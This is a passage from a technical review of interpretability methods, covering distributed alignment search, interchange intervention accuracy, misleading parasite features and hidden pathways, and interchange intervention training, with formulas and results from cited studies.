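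$$2k\,\delta_{\text{disc}} > \varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_{\text{steer}}, \qquad k\,\varepsilon_{\text{spread}} < \varepsilon_{\text{gap}}.$$

The first ensures that a source from the other group changes the output, and the second that a source from the same group doesn't. A suitable $k$ exists when

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}} > \frac{\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_{\text{steer}}}{2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}},$$

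which is the condition in the theorem. It doesn't require any causal relation between the two directions. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

The researchers then looked for parasite features in real models, using a rotation followed by a general linear map on two of the rotated coordinates. In Pythia-1b, they found a direction through which the subject's gender controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

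A simple test exposes this false rule. If the base and source both have a feminine subject, the replacement changes almost nothing, so the model still writes "is" where the rule predicts "are". But this test works only because the model doesn't follow the rule even without a replacement.

The second case is harder to dismiss, because the variable is one that researchers had seriously proposed. In adding 27 and 64, the ones digits sum to 11, so one carries a 1 to the tens. If the source is 18 + 11, which has no carry, replacing the carry variable should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to isolate this variable in Llama-3.1-8B. The slightly more flexible map succeeded, but three further results suggest that it found a parasite feature:

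- The direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb in Pythia, the two could be aligned.
- The researchers could use the same difference between prompts to change the answer by amounts other than ten.
- Removing the two-dimensional subspace lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces gave an average of 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points.

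The removal result is strong but not conclusive. Removing this subspace causes a somewhat larger drop than removing a typical random one, and as Sutter, Yao and colleagues point out, models can compensate for missing components. Llama might also represent the carry nonlinearly, in which case the variable would be real even though the model doesn't use it in this subspace.

Exclusive-or is harder to imitate in this way. Changing the carry always moves the answer in the same direction, but changing one input of an exclusive-or moves the output towards True or towards False depending on the other input. A direction that only pushes the output towards True can't produce both effects, so the steering direction must lead into a computation that already combines two variables by exclusive-or. The input side could still be parasitic if the map connects that direction to an unrelated property of the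 source.

### Activations that no input produces

In a layer with an interaction term, a linear replacement often gives a vector that no input produces, and the rest of the network may respond to it in ways that never occur in normal use.

This can lead to a perfect score for the wrong reason. Take the layer $(a, b, ab)$ again, but let the next layer compute

$$n_1 = \max(0,\, h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - 1), \qquad n_2 = \max(0,\, h_1 - h_2 + h_3 - 1),$$
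$$n_3 = \max(0,\, -h_1 + h_2 + h_3 - 1), \qquad n_4 = \max(0,\, -h_1 - h_2 - h_3 - 1),$$

and let the output be the sign of $h_3 + n_1 - n_2 - n_3 + n_4$. On every real input all four neurons are zero, so the output is just the sign of the stored product. If a researcher replaces $a$ with its opposite, exactly one of the neurons takes the value 2 and reverses the sign. The output is then $a'b$, as the algorithm predicts. Replacing the second coordinate works equally well, and so does replacing both from different sources.

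IIA is 100% for two orthogonal subspaces that the network doesn't use on any real input. The impossibility proof doesn't apply because a nonlinear step follows the layer. Setting the first two coordinates to zero reveals the problem because no answer changes.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such routes hidden pathways, which are parts of a network that are inactive on natural inputs in a given context but influence the output after an intervention. The paper also describes dormant changes, which have no effect in the contexts tested but alter the output in others. In one example, a network with an altered vector gives the expected answer until another input exceeds 0.75, then switches to a third class. Without the intervention, it would switch only above 1. Ruling out all dormant changes would require testing every context.

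Interventions often produce activations that differ from natural ones. The researchers measured this difference for three methods: adding the average difference between two classes, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS. In all three, the altered activations were farther from natural ones than natural samples were from each other. This alone doesn't invalidate the methods, because the difference may not affect the computation being studied.

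Their remedy is to penalise unnatural activations while learning the map. For each replacement, they average the natural vectors that have the intended values of all the variables. If $h_{\text{CL}}$ is this average and $h^{*}$ is the vector after the replacement, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac12\,\lVert h^{*} - h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\,\cos(h^{*}, h_{\text{CL}}).$$

Adding a small multiple of this counterfactual latent loss to the ordinary DAS objective moved the activations of a 7-billion-parameter language model closer to natural ones without reducing IIA. In a small artificial task, a version of the loss restricted to the variables' own subspaces reduced the distance from natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007. It also transferred better to classes that the search hadn't used.

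The penalty reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it, and the researchers have no general way to recognise harmful cases. The penalty also can't make a layer additive. If the layer has an interaction term, a linear map can't reach the intended vector for every combination of base and source. Some distance will remain however long the search runs, which is a sign of an interaction.

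### Several perfect explanations

Even when every intervention succeeds, another algorithm may fit equally well. The counting networks had this problem under general linear maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) show in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that it also arises with whole neurons, in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or. For two algorithms built from simple logic gates, they searched for every way to assign the gates to groups of neurons. They found 159 assignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each algorithm, even after discarding those that a broader assignment already covered. They also searched in the opposite order, first finding parts of the network that compute exclusive-or by themselves and then interpreting each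 part. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

Some of these explanations may be more compatible than they look from the numbers. In the small exclusive-or network, the second layer produces (0, 0), (1, 0) or (2, 1). One researcher could describe it as storing "at least one input is true" and "both are true", and another as storing the number of true inputs. Both descriptions carry the same information, but they differ on how many variables there are and whether they can be changed separately.

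As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2% of all the networks had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of perfect assignments, but using more than four gates did not reduce it significantly further. A task that uses the same variables in more than one way may therefore narrow the range of possible explanations.

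Méloux and colleagues note that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. But it matters for the claim that a network represents two particular variables separately.

### Why replacing both variables is a weaker test

If a layer contains everything that affects the output, replacing the whole layer with its value from a source input always gives the source's answer. If the algorithm's answer depends only on $a$ and $b$, the algorithm also predicts the source's answer when both are replaced from the same source. Any network that solves the task will therefore pass this test, whatever variables the layer represents.

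Using a small subspace makes the test harder to pass but doesn't fix it. The scores below are for the layer $(a, b, ab)$, with the output read from the third neuron.

| Replacement | Dimensions replaced | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|
| One variable, with a rotation | Any number | 69% |
| One variable, with a general linear map | Any number | 75% |
| Both variables from one source | 3 | 100% |
| Both variables from one source | 1 (the third neuron) | 100% |

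The third neuron passes the joint test although it holds only the answer, which doesn't determine $a$ or $b$. We can distinguish a joint subspace from a stored answer only if the network has another output that depends on the two variables differently. For example, if the network also had to output $a$, copying the third neuron would transfer the product but leave the output for $a$ unchanged.

A joint subspace is informative only if it is small, carries both values and not just their combination, and cannot be split so that one value can be set alone. The last condition is the hardest to establish, because failing to find a split may reflect a poor search. DAS has missed known subspaces in both the equality network and BERT.

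### A more discriminating test

A stronger test combines several of these checks on the same layer:

1. Learn one map with a block for each variable, so that the blocks can't overlap. Use rotations first, then general linear maps, and report both.
2. Use two sources, and score four cases separately: changing $a$, changing $b$, changing both from different sources, and using sources with the same values as the base. A single average can hide a complete failure in one of them.
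3. Check isolation, meaning that changing one variable leaves the other intact. If the output depends only on their combination, choose sources that differ from the base in the variable that should stay the same.
4. Fit a joint subspace with the same total number of dimensions as the two blocks, and test it with both variables taken from one source.
5. Repeat the comparison at several sizes.
6. Repeat the search on a random network of the same width, test the map on unseen values, remove the subspaces to see whether performance falls, and measure how far the altered activations are from natural ones.

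RAVEL's city prompts illustrate isolation. If a researcher replaces the language of Paris with that of Tokyo, the model should answer "Japanese" when asked for the language but still place Paris in Europe. Country and continent are harder to separate because a city's country determines its continent. Changing only the country to Japan would leave a Japanese city in Europe, a combination that no real input contains.

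Two blocks that work separately also form a joint subspace, so a joint fit should score at least as well on replacements from one source. A high joint score therefore adds no information when the separate blocks also succeed. The comparison in step 4 is informative when a small joint subspace succeeds but separate blocks of the same total size fail. If both fail, the variables may be absent, the subspaces may be too small, or the search may have been poor.

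Boundless DAS makes step 5 less laborious because it learns where each block begins and ends. But the learned size doesn't measure the interaction dimension, since a block may include harmless directions or leave out parts of the interaction that the network doesn't use. Testing several fixed sizes around the learned one would show whether the extra dimensions matter.

Four of the studies described so far each did some of these checks, but none did all of them on one network. The main results of Geiger and colleagues don't include a joint fit of equal total size. The month-arithmetic study searched separately for its two arguments, Saha and colleagues did not swap values between inputs, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested only one variable.

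## Training a network to keep interacting variables apart

DAS takes a trained network as it is. If the network has merged two variables by the layer under study, no rotation will separate them there. A researcher who controls the training can instead teach the network to keep them apart. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced a method for this two years before DAS. In interchange intervention training, the researcher first assigns each high-level variable to particular neurons. Training then swaps those neurons' values between inputs and adjusts the network's weights to bring its outputs closer to the algorithm's predictions:

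$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{(b,s)} \ell\big(f_{V\leftarrow s}(b),\; g_{\theta,\,N\leftarrow s}(b)\big).$$

Here $f_{V\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's output on base $b$ when variable $V$ takes its value from source $s$. The second term is the network's output when the assigned neurons $N$ take their values from $s$, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch between the two outputs. Interchange training changes the weights $\theta$ and keeps the assignment fixed, whereas DAS minimises a loss of the same form by changing the alignment map while $\theta$ stays fixed. In interchange training, weights before the swap affect both the base run and the source run, so both runs contribute to their updates.

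If the loss reaches zero, every term in the sum is zero, so the network gives the predicted output on every swap for the pairs in the sum. This guarantee doesn't extend to other pairs.

A network for logical "and" illustrates the method. It has two hidden neurons,

$$h_1 = 0.45\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.50\,x_2,$$

and outputs True when their sum exceeds 1, which is correct on all four inputs. Geiger and colleagues assign $x_1$ to the first neuron and $x_2$ to the second. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 0), replacing the first neuron should give True, but the sum is only 0.95. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way. A single training update raises the two large weights to 0.5012 and 0.5512 and lowers the threshold to 0.9488, after which every swap succeeds.

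The two small weights are still 0.05 after the update, so each neuron depends slightly on the other input. Training has widened the margin enough that this mixing no longer changes an answer. A general linear map could have separated the inputs exactly without changing any weights, because the layer is additive and the two inputs have different directions.

### A pointer task

The largest gains came on a task with a conditional interaction. The input is a grid of four handwritten digits. The network should report the top right digit if the top left digit is 0 to 3, the bottom left digit if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom right digit if it is 7 to 9. The training grids never had a 1, 2 or 3 in the top right, a 4, 5 or 6 in the bottom left, or a 0, 7, 8 or 9 in the bottom right, so researchers could test whether the network applied the rule to digits in positions where it had never seen them.

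Geiger and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, and divided an early layer into four quadrants, one for each digit. They replaced one variable at a time. Since all four variables take the values 0 to 9, they also moved activations between quadrants, for instance from the bottom left of the source image to the top right of the base image.

| Training | Correct test answers | IIA, training grids | IIA, test grids |
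|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, plus classifiers that read each digit from its quadrant | 0% | 89.4% | 20.5% |
| Interchange, without moves between quadrants | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |
| Ordinary, with image quadrants swapped in the input | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| Interchange, plus the classifiers | 96.0% | 99.1% | 96.6% |

Interchange training without moves between quadrants gives almost perfect scores on the training grids but fails completely on the test, because those moves are the only swaps that put a 2 in the top right. Swapping parts of the images themselves gets within a few points of interchange training with those moves.

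These two methods are so close partly because the assigned layer is near the input. Each quadrant there still contains something like a picture of its digit, so replacing the quadrant is much like replacing the picture. High IIA in this layer therefore doesn't show that the network has recognised the digits. Ordinary training also kept the digits mostly apart in this layer, reaching 88.8% on the training grids. Geiger and colleagues attribute this to convolution, which computes each part of a layer from the nearby part of the one before. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It established that researchers can train with swaps, but it didn't test whether doing so can separate variables that a network would otherwise merge.

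### Leaving enough layers to combine the variables

Geiger and colleagues found that assigning the digits to layers near ResNet's output was ineffective. In a language task with BERT, they found that assigning the relation between two phrases to one of the first few layers lowered accuracy, while layer 6 and later layers gave near-perfect results. The network needs to do enough computation before the assigned layer to produce the variable, and enough after it to use the variable. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method to forecast blood sugar, also notes that different assignments can give different results.

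For exclusive-or, a nonlinear step has to come after the assigned layer. If only a weighted sum and a threshold follow that layer, no linear swap can set one variable alone. This limit holds for every choice of weights, so more training won't remove it.

One more nonlinear layer is enough. Let $a$ and $b$ be +1 or −1, each on its own neuron, and let the next layer compute $\max(0, a+b)$ and $\max(0, -a-b)$. The sum of these two, minus 1, is

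$$|a+b| - 1,$$

which is 1 when the values match and −1 when they differ. Replacing $a$ with $a'$ gives $|a'+b|-1$, the right answer for every base and source. Logical "and" doesn't need the extra layer.

The networks trained on the two-pairs equality task merged most of the information about the two relations by their second layer. Interchange training could in principle delay the merging by one layer, since a third ReLU layer follows, but no further, because the third layer feeds directly into a weighted sum.

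### Why orthogonal blocks can still leak

A simpler method, training the network with a penalty that keeps two blocks of neurons orthogonal, would not keep the variables apart, because separate blocks are always orthogonal, whatever they contain. In the layer $(a, b, a, b)$, the first two neurons are orthogonal to the last two, but each pair holds both variables.

A stronger penalty compares what the blocks contain. It multiplies each coordinate of one block by each coordinate of the other, averages each product over many inputs, and penalises any average that isn't zero. This catches the copies in $(a, b, a, b)$ but misses other kinds of mixing. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. If one block holds $a+b$ and the other holds $a-b$, the average of their product, $a^2-b^2$, is zero, although each block depends equally on both variables. If one block holds $a$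 and the other holds $b$ and $ab$, the average products are again zero, but multiplying $b$ by $ab$ gives $a$, so the second block determines both variables.

*Learning task-specific subspaces via interventional post-training of speech foundation models* (Cox and Barker, 2026) combines this penalty with a loss that specifies what each block should contain, in order to separate who is speaking from what the person says. A speech synthesiser produced 8,192 training recordings, with each of 32 voices reading the same 256 texts. The data are interventional in that Cox and Barker could change the voice without changing the text, or the text without changing the voice. They did not swap activations inside a network.

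They took the output of a frozen speech model, averaged it over time, and passed it through a small trainable network. That network produces 768 numbers, half for content and half for the speaker. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{con}}\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{content}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{speaker}}\big) + \lambda_{\text{orth}}\,\lVert Z_{\text{content}}^{\top} Z_{\text{speaker}}\rVert_F^2 .$$

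The two losses in brackets are contrastive. In the speaker block, training pulls recordings of the same voice together and pushes recordings of different voices apart. In the content block, it does the same with recordings of the same or different texts. The last term penalizes products between blocks. Each row of a matrix $Z$ is one recording, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

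To see what each block contained, Cox and Barker tested both blocks on two tasks with real recordings. The first was to decide whether two recordings have the same speaker, scored by equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally common. Guessing gives 50%. The second was to recognise spoken keywords. The results below are for three speech models.

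| Task and model | Without the small network | Intended block | Other block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker error, wav2vec 2.0 | 45.5% | 36.8% | 43.2% |
| Speaker error, HuBERT | 36.4% | 27.2% | 42.6% |
| Speaker error, WavLM | 38.7% | 24.7% | 42.5% |
| Keyword accuracy, wav2vec 2.0 | 81.2% | 46.8% | 40.3% |
| Keyword accuracy, HuBERT | 95.7% | 89.7% | 85.1% |
| Keyword accuracy, WavLM | 96.9% | 93.0% | 84.9% |

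The method separates speaker information fairly well but content less well. With HuBERT and WavLM, about 85% of keywords can still be recognised from the speaker block. Cox and Barker say that either the task needs little content information or a substantial amount leaks between the blocks.

Cox and Barker also trained networks with only one block and no orthogonality penalty. In all six comparisons, the block from joint training revealed more about the wrong variable than the block trained alone. With WavLM, for example, keyword accuracy in the speaker block was 84.9% after joint training and 81.5% after separate training. So the penalty didn't prevent leakage, though it may have reduced it. The two blocks share a hidden layer in joint training, which could itself add leakage, and Cox and Barker did not train a joint network without the penalty.

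### When theory guarantees separation

Research on generative models gives conditions under which training must separate variables, even without labels. The usual setting is an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses each image into a few numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, divide these numbers into blocks and require the decoder to be additive:

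$$x = \sum_{B} f^{(B)}(z_B).$$

An image of two balls fits this form if each ball adds its own part and neither hides the other. If the true process is also additive and the autoencoder rebuilds every training image exactly, each learned block corresponds to one true block. The theorem doesn't determine the order of the blocks or how each encodes its contents, so a ball's position may appear in unfamiliar coordinates.

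The proof also assumes that the true process is smooth, invertible and "sufficiently nonlinear". The true variables must vary continuously over a connected region, and each block's decoder must give different outputs for different values. The proof allows the variables to be statistically dependent.

The nonlinearity is essential because an image that is a linear function of $a$ and $b$ is also a linear function of $a+b$ and $a-b$, and exact reconstruction doesn't determine which pair is the true one. The counting networks had a similar ambiguity between a single count and two running counts. The theorem extends to interactions that a known change of scale removes, such as a product of positive parts.

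Under the same assumptions, the decoder is also correct on new combinations of values that appeared separately in training. Lachapelle and colleagues trained autoencoders on images of two balls that were never both in the upper half. On images with both balls in the upper half, the match between learned and true variables scored 89.5 out of 100 with an additive decoder and 73.7 with an unrestricted one.

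Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, allow some interaction between blocks. Their principle is that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. They measure complexity by derivatives, and their terms differ from those used here: two variables that merely add up have a "first-order interaction". A second-order interaction allows products. For two single-number variables, the most general function they permit at that order is

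$$f(a,b) = f_1(a) + f_2(b) + c\,ab,$$

where $c$ is a fixed vector, so the interaction takes up at most one dimension. Between blocks of $p$ and $q$ numbers, it can take up at most $pq$.

The theorem again recovers the blocks up to their order and internal coordinates, and a companion theorem covers new combinations. Recovery requires the learned decoder to obey the same limit on interactions between blocks. If the decoder split one concept across two blocks, it would have to produce a complex interaction between them, which the limit rules out. This argument works only if every concept is internally complex. For a single number $a$ at second order, the third derivative with respect to $a$ must never vanish. The layer $(a, b, ab)$ doesn't qualify even when $a$ and $b$ are continuous, because all its third derivatives are zero. Brady and colleagues prove their results up to second order and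 conjecture that they hold at higher orders.

In practice, they approximate the limit by penalising the decoder for attending to several blocks when it draws the same pixel. They also penalise unnecessary information in the latent numbers. On images of simple shapes, one of their two measures of separation was 57.0 with neither penalty, 73.8 with the first, 92.8 with the second and 95.0 with both, so the information penalty alone produced most of the improvement.

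These theorems don't directly cover the hidden layers of a classifier. The closest match treats a layer's activation vectors as the images and the high-level variables as the latent numbers. But true-or-false variables don't vary continuously, and a variable stored along a straight line is the linear case that the additive theorem excludes. A layer may also merge inputs that share an answer, so that no decoder could recover the variables from it. Even if the theorems applied, they would only establish how the layer depends on the variables, not whether the rest of the network uses them separately.

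### Accuracy and new combinations

Interchange training doesn't have to lower task accuracy. On the pointer task's training grids, accuracy was 99.6% after interchange training and 99.1% after ordinary training. In the speech study, however, keyword accuracy fell for every model, by as much as 34 points with wav2vec 2.0. Cox and Barker suggest that the contrastive loss favours information about whole sentences over single words, so the drop may come more from the choice of loss function than from separating the variables.

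The evidence on new combinations is mixed. Geiger and colleagues also trained a network to follow commands such as "walk to the yellow square" on a grid. They assigned the target's size, colour and shape to three blocks of one vector, and its horizontal and vertical distances to the two halves of another. Each test used a pair of values that had appeared only separately in training. Scores are the percentage of action sequences that were exactly correct.

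| Unseen pair | Ordinary | With classifiers | Interchange | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow and square | 56.0 | 76.9 | 74.1 | 80.4 |
| Small and cylinder | 41.7 | 39.5 | 65.7 | 74.8 |
| South and west | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 14.7 |

Separate blocks help with colour and size but hardly at all with direction. A target to the south-west requires an action sequence with three left turns, so the network may have failed to produce the sequence even if it stored the two distances separately.

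### A second copy outside the assigned blocks

Interchange training replaces only the assigned neurons, so the network can still use others. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) discusses a network that should compute $3x+2$ and has three nodes, only one of them assigned. Suppose the assigned node holds $3x+2$, the others hold $x$ and $-x$, and the output is the sum of all three. Every swap of the assigned node gives the predicted result because the other two cancel, but replacing only one of those two changes the output.

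Strict interchange intervention training, the remedy proposed by Gupta and colleagues, also swaps unassigned parts of the network and penalises any departure from the correct answer. They used it to train small transformers to carry out known algorithms, with each step assigned to an attention head or an MLP. In the 16 models they analysed most closely, every tested swap of an assigned part had the predicted effect, and swaps of unassigned parts left the answers unchanged. Networks trained without the extra penalty also responded as predicted to swaps of assigned parts, but some of their unassigned parts had large effects on the output.

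Strict training limits what a second copy can do but doesn't necessarily remove the copy. The layer $(a, b, ab)$ followed by four normally inactive neurons passed every swap of $a$ and $b$, although the network used only the stored product on real inputs. This network would also pass the strict test, because the four neurons reverse the change when the stored product is replaced.

Gupta and colleagues also found that their results depended on the type of intervention. When they replaced activations with their averages, only the assigned parts mattered, but when they set activations to zero, some unassigned parts mattered too. They say this may mean that the networks don't entirely follow the intended algorithms, but note that many researchers consider zeroing activations unreliable.

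As a next step, they suggest assigning variables to subspaces instead of whole heads and MLPs. A network trained this way could hold two interacting variables in known subspaces of one layer, so researchers could test directly whether DAS finds them.
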